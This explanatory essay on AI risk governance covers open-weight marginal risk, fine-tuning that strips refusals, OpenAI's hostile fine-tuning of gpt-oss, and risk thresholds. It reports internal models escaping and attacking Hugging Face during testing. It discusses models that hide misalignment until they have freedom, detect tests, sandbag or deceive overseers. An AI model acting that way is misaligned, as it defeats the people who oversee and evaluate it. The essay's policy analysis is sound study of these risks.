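The Knight Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, which finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, compares a focus on models to the response to Hurricane Katrina. The failure of the levees led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The comparison is a fair warning against fixing one cause and ignoring the rest, but a model, like a weak levee, can still reasonably be called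 dangerous when other failures contribute to the harm.

### Measuring what an open model adds

If most defences are outside the model, a developer considering publishing a model's weights needs to know how much publication would add to existing dangers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating this marginal risk.

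They start from five differences between open-weight and closed models. More people can get an open-weight model, and they can modify it more freely and run it on their own computers. The developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. These differences also bring benefits. For example, researchers can study the model directly, and a hospital can use it without sending patient data to another company.

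The method has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues worked through them for two kinds of misuse and reached opposite results.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who is behind it | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
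| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools, some of them free | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images |
| 3. Assess the defences without open models | Defenders use similar tools, repair flaws and pay people who report them | Platforms can take images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removals |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with open models | People have made vast numbers of images, and non-experts can now target specific individuals |
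| 5. Judge how easily defences could adapt | Fairly easily, since models help defenders too and defenders know their own systems | With difficulty, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and the balance does not shift dramatically | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

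Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete. They concluded that those studies had failed to show that open models increased the risks, not that the risks were small. For biological weapons, they cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack.

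The low risk rating for software flaws needs revisiting, because people using newer models are finding far more real flaws in some critical software. This may have helped defenders more than attackers, but it weakens the assumption that the balance between them would not shift dramatically. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences improved, so a rating from early 2024 is a poor guide to the risk from 2026 models.

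They also acknowledge that the method does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot settle by itself whether to release a model, and that it cannot cover risks nobody has thought of. They set aside AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative.

Step 4 is especially hard to apply to catastrophes. Investigators could find the intimate images and the people they harmed, but an assessor who waits for real cases of an engineered pandemic will report no evidence until the first attack, so step 4 has to rely on experiments for risks of this kind. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open models as evidence of safety.

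### When danger travels with the model

The deployment view works best when a developer controls how people use its model, and less well when that control fails or when no user intends harm.

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its abilities without the filters, monitoring and account checks that surrounded it. The view that danger lies in deployment can account for part of this case, because protecting the weights is a defence outside the model. But protection is expensive, and a developer must measure what each model can do with its safeguards removed to tell which models need the most. After a theft, only society's defences remain, such as screening of DNA synthesis orders.

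A developer may not notice that its model's weights have been stolen. To detect such theft, O'Keefe suggested in the newsletter *Jural Networks* in January 2025 that developers hide the key to a cryptocurrency wallet in the weights and watch whether anyone takes the money.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies said that six China-based companies had used distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The company that trains the new model, rather than the original developer, chooses its safeguards.

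**The developer publishes the weights.** Publication is a form of deployment, so on the deployment view the danger lies in the release, not the model. But a developer makes this choice once, for every user and every purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases of 2025. When outsiders found that an April update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

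*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the research organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends treating an open-weight model as past a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. It also recommends judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it, since such a group could remove the safeguards and pass the result to people who lack the skill to remove them.

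Tse and colleagues keep much of the deployment view, since they also say that whether a capability is acceptable can depend on how well society can withstand its misuse. They recommend delaying the irreversible step where possible. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, giving the model to vetted security partners first and releasing it for download only after further safety evaluations.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspected in 2024 that open and closed releases might not differ much in safety if the main defences were elsewhere. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they added that restricting access to models gains a few months at most, because open models are only months behind closed ones. They would rather spend money on DNA screening and on security for hospitals, schools and power grids. Their argument is persuasive for a model that matches what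 is already public, but much less so for the first open model with a dangerous new ability. A few months could also be valuable if defenders used them well.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can undo a model's refusals. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can be enough. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. People who think the danger lies in deployment can easily account for this, because their view never relied on refusals.

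The problem also affects closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers had removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through the fine-tuning access that OpenAI offered. A company that sells such access can at least monitor it and shut it off.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals much more easily than it can supply extensive knowledge the model lacks, so some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models given safeguards after training, although an attacker can still supply the missing information through a search tool. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues find that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general habits such as refusing harmful requests. Filtering is the best support for O'Keefe's reply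 because it is a safety measure inside the model that can survive even when the people deploying the model are hostile.

**The model does harm by itself.** Narayanan and Kapoor's premises concern users who hide their intentions, so they barely apply to harm that no user wanted. Such harm has already occurred on a small scale. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them.

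In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the main defences against misalignment are outside the model, including secure infrastructure and human control over important decisions. They called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. If a robot broke traffic laws or stole in order to fetch paperclips quickly, they argued, its operators would stop using it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

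That filter should catch clumsy models but is less reliable against a model that behaves well until it has more freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem that better detection can address. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that controls are enough without alignment, which means making a model reliably act as its developer intends.

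Two later papers defend versions of the deployment view for AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that a model's input does not show what its user intends or has authorised, so developers should enforce limits at the point where the agent acts. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) says that "rogueness" measures the distance between a model's behaviour and a line that people drew, and is therefore not a property of the model. But people also set speed limits, and a car's top speed is still a property of the car. A tendency to break through restrictions would likewise stay with a model in every setting that failed to suppress it. The deployment view can account for this tendency only by assuming that outside controls will hold against the model, which becomes harder to defend as models get better at finding flaws in software.

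### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

OpenAI faced several of these problems before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of danger when anyone can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to find out how dangerous malicious users could make the model.

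OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical experts and a computing budget of at least $1 million but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing requests and trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, or in hacking, with a computer terminal. They left out automated AI research because the model was not close to a dangerous level in that area. OpenAI did not release the modified versions.

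The researchers tested whether these versions would reach "High" under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers harms of at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High in both fields. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse. They also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

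The training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. On a test covering the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified model beat the experts' score of about 20 percent, but it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. But SecureBio, a nonprofit that took part in further tests, found that the modified versions performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

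Training the model for hacking made little difference. The modified model still performed worse than o3, and none of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, bad use of tools and giving up too soon.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model had not reached High in either field. Another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model might add a little biological risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

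The researchers gave gpt-oss extra training and tools that they did not give the rival open models, so they probably overstated its lead and therefore its marginal risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected developers to avoid building strong attacks on their own models, but OpenAI built one. The result allowed OpenAI to release the model, so the study does not show what the company would have published if the result had been worse.

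The worst-case estimate is less certain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. Nobody tested whether a novice with the modified model could make anything dangerous. An attacker might also gain something by restoring the biology material that OpenAI had removed from the training data. The removal seems to have had little effect, though, since o4-mini, whose training data was not filtered this way, did about equally well in biology.

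Attackers can also keep the model's weights indefinitely and apply methods developed after OpenAI's 2025 tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that assessing the worst case for an open model requires testing it under malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to make such estimates rigorous.

Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open releases could reach High through small steps. If each of ten releases raised an attacker's chance of success by 10 percent over the one before, that chance would end up about 2.6 times as high as at the start. They therefore recommended considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk. Some developers later used marginal risk as a reason to relax their safeguards.

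### Criteria for calling the model itself dangerous

It makes sense to call a model itself dangerous, rather than some use of it, when it can remain dangerous outside its developer's control. Four criteria can help identify such cases. The model must be able to enable catastrophic harm without its safeguards, because otherwise theft or publication adds little to the danger. At least one of the other three must also hold: the release is irreversible, an attacker could realistically steal the weights, or the model could do the harm without a malicious user. If none of these three holds, the developer can still contain the danger by controlling deployment.

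The table applies these criteria to gpt-oss-120b and to ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 and offered only through its own service. The threshold for catastrophic harm comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the answers are based on OpenAI's assessments from mid-2025.

| Criterion | gpt-oss-120b (open weights) | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI's service only) |
|---|---|---|
| Could it enable catastrophic harm without safeguards? | Probably not; it stayed below High in biology and hacking even after hostile training | Possibly; OpenAI treated it as High in biology |
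| Is the release irreversible? | Yes | No; OpenAI can change or withdraw it |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Nobody needs to, since anyone can download them | Yes, if an attacker gets past OpenAI's security |
| Could it cause catastrophic harm without a malicious user? | Unlikely; it completed no simulated network attack without hints, though Wallace and colleagues did not test how it behaves when left to itself | Unlikely; OpenAI judged it well below High in hacking |

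By these criteria, gpt-oss-120b was not a dangerous model in August 2025, even though OpenAI had given up all control over it. Better fine-tuning methods could make it dangerous later, and OpenAI could not recall the copies. ChatGPT Agent was a stronger candidate for a dangerous model. OpenAI had reason to treat the model itself as dangerous if a capable attacker could have stolen its weights. Otherwise, the danger depended on how well OpenAI controlled the service.

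## How much risk is too much, 2024–2025

A model that could enable a catastrophe may still be very unlikely to do so, and its developer has to decide how large a chance is acceptable. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced.

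Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed, as did companies from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to explain how they had chosen their thresholds, to give examples of situations they would consider intolerable, and to publish safety frameworks before the next AI summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below their thresholds.

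The promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own threshold. It could base the threshold on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting, as long as someone could assess whether the model had crossed it. A company could therefore keep its promise by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), described four ways to set a threshold.

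| Type | What it measures | What it misses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of calculation that went into training the model | Small models with dangerous abilities | More than 10²⁵ operations in training |
| Capability | What the model can do | Who would misuse it, and what would stop them | The model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen |
| Risk | The probability and size of a harm | Little in principle, but the estimates are unreliable | At most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands |
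| Outcome | Whether the model would enable an attack that the developer has described in advance | Attacks that nobody thought to describe | The model would let a small, unskilled group carry out a biological attack |

A developer knows roughly how much compute training a model will take before the model exists to be tested. Compute is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, and some laws use it that way. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, and many large models have only harmless abilities.

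In February 2025, Meta adopted outcome thresholds, which test whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of attack scenarios. If two rival models each enabled the same attack, a literal reading of "uniquely" would exempt both.

Capability thresholds are the most common type. METR counted them in 9 of 12 published policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). They are easier to test than risk thresholds, but setting one involves a decision about risk that the developer usually doesn't state. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the biological thresholds of six member companies. Amazon's threshold was "material uplift" to a non-expert, Anthropic's was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education, and OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices.

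None of these phrases gives an amount. If novices succeed in 2 attempts out of 100 with a search engine and in 4 out of 100 with a model, one developer could call the difference significant and another could dismiss it. The Forum acknowledged that developers have to use their own judgement and suggested that the industry agree on a meaning. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still described "meaningful uplift" as lacking the numbers needed to enforce it consistently.

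### Limits on the risk itself

Other dangerous industries often state the acceptable risk directly. Under US aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

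Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, asked whether AI developers should also use risk thresholds. They consider these more principled than capability thresholds because a capability matters only for the harm it might lead to. A developer that looks only at capabilities may restrict a model whose dangerous ability nobody can use, or release one whose ability seems modest but is available to many attackers.

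Risk thresholds also let companies compare different dangers in the same units. Without them, a company might unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has an expensive model ready to sell, that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. If a regulator sets the limit, the company can look for the cheapest way to meet it, so the regulator does not have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date.

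The main difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about terrorists and weaknesses in national defences.

A company also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easier. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors about different stages of an attack. Using separate assessors would make it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate, although the company would still choose them.

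Their proposal combines the two kinds of threshold:

1. Choose a limit on the probability and severity of a harm.
2. Map the ways in which a model could lead to that harm.
3. Estimate the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Test models for that capability.

Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeds the limit, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This seems sensible while the estimates are poor, but it weakens one of the arguments for having a limit, because a company that can override the limit can still persuade itself to release the model.

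Other industries offer little guidance on how to set an acceptable level of risk. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across the industries and countries in one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere. Maritime regulators, for example, looked to aviation to work out how much benefit should offset a death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. That method would work badly for AI if much of its value comes from scientific advances that never appear in a developer's revenue.

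What a risk limit covers matters as much as the number. US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. An AI developer that applied the larger figure to each of three dangers separately would allow about three times the risk. Ten developers that each used up the same limit would together create about ten times the risk that any one of them reported.

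### A worked example

The earlier example of a biological attack can show how a risk threshold works. Attackers have to obtain, grow and spread a pathogen that would kill 5,000 people. A model that helps them grow it raises their chance of success from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

Suppose five groups attempt an attack each year, and the developer's limit is a 1 in 10,000 (0.01 percent) yearly chance that an attack succeeds because of the model. This limit is not especially strict. Under British rules for transporting dangerous substances, the same yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable.

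The model adds 0.9 percentage points to each group's chance, so across five groups it adds about 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 percent a year. (The exact figure is 4.4 percent, because two groups might succeed in the same year.) If safeguards stop 95 percent of the uplift, 0.225 percent a year remains. That is 22.5 times the limit, so the developer should not release the model.

The table shows what happens when one of the inputs changes.

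| Attempts | Share of uplift that safeguards stop | Added yearly risk | Compared with the limit of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five a year | None | 4.5% | 450 times the limit |
| Five a year | 95% | 0.225% | 22.5 times the limit |
| One every five years | 95% | 0.009% | Just under |
| Five a year | 99.8% | 0.009% | Just under |

The verdict would stay the same if the estimated number of attempts were off by a factor of ten, but not if it were off by a factor of 25, which is quite possible. Without the model, five attempts a year would produce about one successful attack every 200 years, and one attempt every five years would produce about one every 5,000 years. Several decades without a successful attack would fit either assumption. Intelligence agencies might know about failed attempts, but a developer usually would not. Two honest developers could therefore get the same test results for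 the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

The success rates are just as hard to estimate. If 100 volunteers attempted a harmless version of the whole task with the model's help, about one would succeed, and without the model probably none would. A study of that size could not reliably distinguish a tenfold increase from no increase. Analysts therefore estimate the chance of success at each stage separately and multiply the results, which also multiplies the errors. If the estimate for each of the three stages is three times too high, the final estimate is 27 times too high, which is enough to reverse the verdict.

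The limit can also conflict with a simple comparison of lives lost and lives saved. With safeguards that stop 95 percent of the uplift, the model would be expected to cause about 11 deaths a year. If it also helped doctors save 20 lives a year, releasing it would save lives on average, even though its risk is 22 times the limit. Koessler and colleagues would allow larger benefits to justify a higher limit. Anyone who thinks a sudden loss of 5,000 people is worse than 5,000 separate deaths has a reason to keep the limit where it is.

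### Putting numbers on test results

A developer can avoid guessing how many attackers there are by attaching numbers to test results instead. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recommended treating a model as an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at any stage of an attack:

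- raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale
- takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert performance, if that is a gain of at least 10 points

To measure how much a model helps, researchers give some volunteers internet access and others internet access plus the model, and experts then score their work. Raman and colleagues set the thresholds below the point at which a novice performs as well as an expert, to leave a margin of safety, especially for open-weight models.

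They also wanted thresholds that would not discourage careful measurement. A developer that detects a small effect, such as a 10 percent improvement in accuracy alone, should investigate further but should not have to treat the model as intolerable. Otherwise developers would have a reason to run tests too crude to find anything. If the range of uncertainty around a result includes the threshold, the developer should test more people.

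These rules are much easier to apply than a risk threshold, but they can miss a large increase in a small probability. In the worked example, the model raises the chance of growing the pathogen from 2 percent to 20 percent. Because the gain is only 18 points, the model passes the 25-point test, even though it makes a successful attack ten times as likely. The comparison with experts would flag the model only if experts succeeded no more than 38 percent of the time.

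To address the danger that a model deceives its testers, Raman and colleagues also suggested treating a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell a test from real use at least 60 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent), unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. They had low confidence in this figure and pointed out that a model able to recognise tests could hide this ability by answering at random.

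Their list of intolerable risks is much broader than the developers' lists. It includes large-scale discrimination, harmful misinformation and mass unemployment, mostly without numerical thresholds. They are also stricter than Koessler and colleagues about benefits, which they would weigh against substantial risks but never against intolerable ones. They would set some thresholds without counting safeguards, because people can get around almost all safeguards. On that view, the relevant figure in the worked example is 4.5 percent, even if the developer claims to have stopped most of the uplift.

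### Estimates of real risks

Researchers have begun to make estimates like the worked example's for real threats. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses past attacks, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events to turn test results into a yearly risk. It considers what would happen if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

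The increase of 0.85 percentage points is 85 times the limit in the worked example, though it applies to AI systems in general rather than a single model. A 25-point threshold may also be too high, since in the report a 10-point rise in ability is enough to produce this increase.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with broad forecasting experience. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. That rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The predictions were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

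One estimate implies a nearly sevenfold increase and the other a fivefold increase. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both depend heavily on expert judgement, and experts who read the same research may share the same mistakes. The survey also shows why a limit has to apply to the risk that AI adds rather than to total risk. The estimated total risk before any of the new abilities was 0.3 percent, which is already 30 times a limit of 0.01 percent.

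Cyberattacks are common enough to provide better data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks nine kinds of attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which connect such estimates so that new evidence about one step updates the estimates for the others.

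In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used a similar method to ask how far a developer would have to restrict a model that can carry out a complete network attack. For each kind of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

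One test of what models can do is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model released before 2026 had completed it, but two released in April 2026 have. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in a first evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one.

Anterola and colleagues calculated that to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public release would give them. This implies that a public release would add roughly $67 billion in damage a year. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the added damage would be about $13 billion by the same reasoning, still well over the $1 billion limit.

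The conclusion that public release would exceed $1 billion therefore does not depend much on the total cost of cybercrime. The 1.5 percent figure is much weaker, because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, including how much each kind of restriction reduces misuse. They present the figure as a target for auditors to check and have no evidence that any existing restriction meets it.

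They declined to give a number for biological weapons because they judged the evidence too thin. Even for cyberattacks, they based their threshold on capability rather than on the dollar estimate. They proposed that a developer strengthen its safeguards once a model, given a fixed computing budget, completes the whole simulated attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero. They justified this threshold by noting that models had recently begun to finish the exercise sometimes, after never having done so.

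### Who should decide what counts as severe

A risk threshold needs a severity as well as a probability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plans for AI that matches or exceeds highly skilled people at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It defines severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" but leaves the exact threshold of severity open.

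They say that a self-driving car crash is not severe harm, because fatal crashes already happen regularly, and that the permanent destruction of humanity clearly is. Everything in between is "the purview of society", which should decide according to its own tolerance for risk.

The definition matters because it determines which risks a developer must prevent in advance. For most technologies, Shah and colleagues prefer that developers release a product in stages, watch for problems and fix them. They think that rules made too early often do more harm than good. But developers can't wait for a severe harm to occur before acting. Shah and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis.

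Society has good reasons to set the minimum threshold. Most of the people a catastrophe would kill are neither customers nor shareholders of the company that built the model. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and Raman and colleagues add that damage a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic for a poor one. They cite a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

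But Google cannot avoid the decision by leaving it to society. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 sets the threshold for cyberattacks at "additional expected harm at severe scale", so its staff need some idea of what "severe" means whenever they assess a model. If Google published a provisional figure, outsiders could challenge it, as Kasirzadeh did when Anthropic published its floor. Google also signed the Seoul commitments, under which companies set their own thresholds with input from governments.

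The rule about regular harms also has a problem, because billion-dollar cyberattacks would stop counting as severe if AI made them monthly, even though society would be worse off than when they were rare. It would be better to ask whether a harm was regular before AI contributed to it.

It is also unclear who would act for society. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced at the end of the Seoul summit that 27 countries would work together on shared risk thresholds. Nearly two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that the usual test of acceptable risk was still a capability threshold. Lawmakers in California and New York have set a minimum level of harm, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A minimum like this would cover the attack in the worked example, but without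 a limit on probability, the developer could not tell whether 0.225 percent a year is too much.

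## The first models treated as possibly catastrophic, 2025

When OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks. By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each released a model with extra protections against its use for weapons. None had found that its model was past a threshold, but each added the protections because it could no longer be sure the model was harmless without them.

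### Five tests, and why persuasion fell outside them

OpenAI tracks a capability closely, testing every major model for it, only if the risk passes five tests:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** in at least one plausible scenario, the harm reaches OpenAI's floor of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
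- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

Three categories passed: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI listed five others for further research, including nuclear weapons and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a safety test). Persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked since 2023, was in neither group.

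OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed. The table applies the criteria to a model that could help someone swing a national election.

| Test | Does it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Probably | A model could tailor messages to millions of voters, and the winner could start a war |
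| Measurable | Doubtful | Researchers can measure whether a message changes a reader's mind, but not whether a campaign would change a result |
| Severe | Doubtful | A manipulated election reaches the floor only through what the winner does afterwards |
| Net new | Partly | Governments and parties ran large campaigns before 2021, but a few people with little money could not |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Doubtful | Opinions usually shift slowly and opponents can reply, although an election is hard to undo |

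The result depends heavily on OpenAI's definition of harm, which covers deaths, grave injuries and financial losses but not the loss of a fair election in itself. Shevlane and colleagues included severe disruption of the political order in their 2023 measure of extreme harm. By that measure, persuasion would easily pass the third test, though it could still fail the second and fifth.

The removal did not free any existing model from restrictions. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, OpenAI's recent models had reached only "medium" for persuasion, which the 2023 rules allowed. Unlike the new rules, the 2023 rules would have blocked a model that still scored "high" for persuasion after safeguards.

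Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, including by swinging elections or producing highly effective propaganda. It would instead restrict the use of its products in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations. Courtney Radsch, a director at the Open Markets Institute, criticised the change.

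OpenAI's substitute, monitoring, can find a campaign only after it has begun, and only if somebody recognises it. A test before release would at least show whether a new model was much more persuasive than the last one. OpenAI argues that this sort of work belongs elsewhere in the company. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher there, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

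Some critics of the framework agreed with this part of it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay otherwise hard on the company, calls the removal right. Its author worries little about models that change people's political views and somewhat more about models that manipulate or deceive. OpenAI kept part of that second concern on its research list, which covers models that deceive their overseers and models that trick people during a cyberattack.

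By November 2025, however, Google DeepMind listed harmful manipulation among the four domains where it thought severe risks were most likely to arise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* later included manipulation too.

### High and Critical

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability for each category OpenAI tracks. A High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", meaning it could make a known kind of attack more likely or more frequent. A Critical capability "could introduce unprecedented new pathways" to such harm.

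| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
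| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

In biology, OpenAI associates High with more frequent terrorist attacks using known agents, and Critical with a new agent that could kill millions of people. OpenAI can sell a High model once it has adequate safeguards. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate, which it had not done as of April 2025.

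The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Each automated test has a score, set in advance, that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. The group also considers other evidence, such as how reliable the tests are, so the scores alone do not determine the decision.

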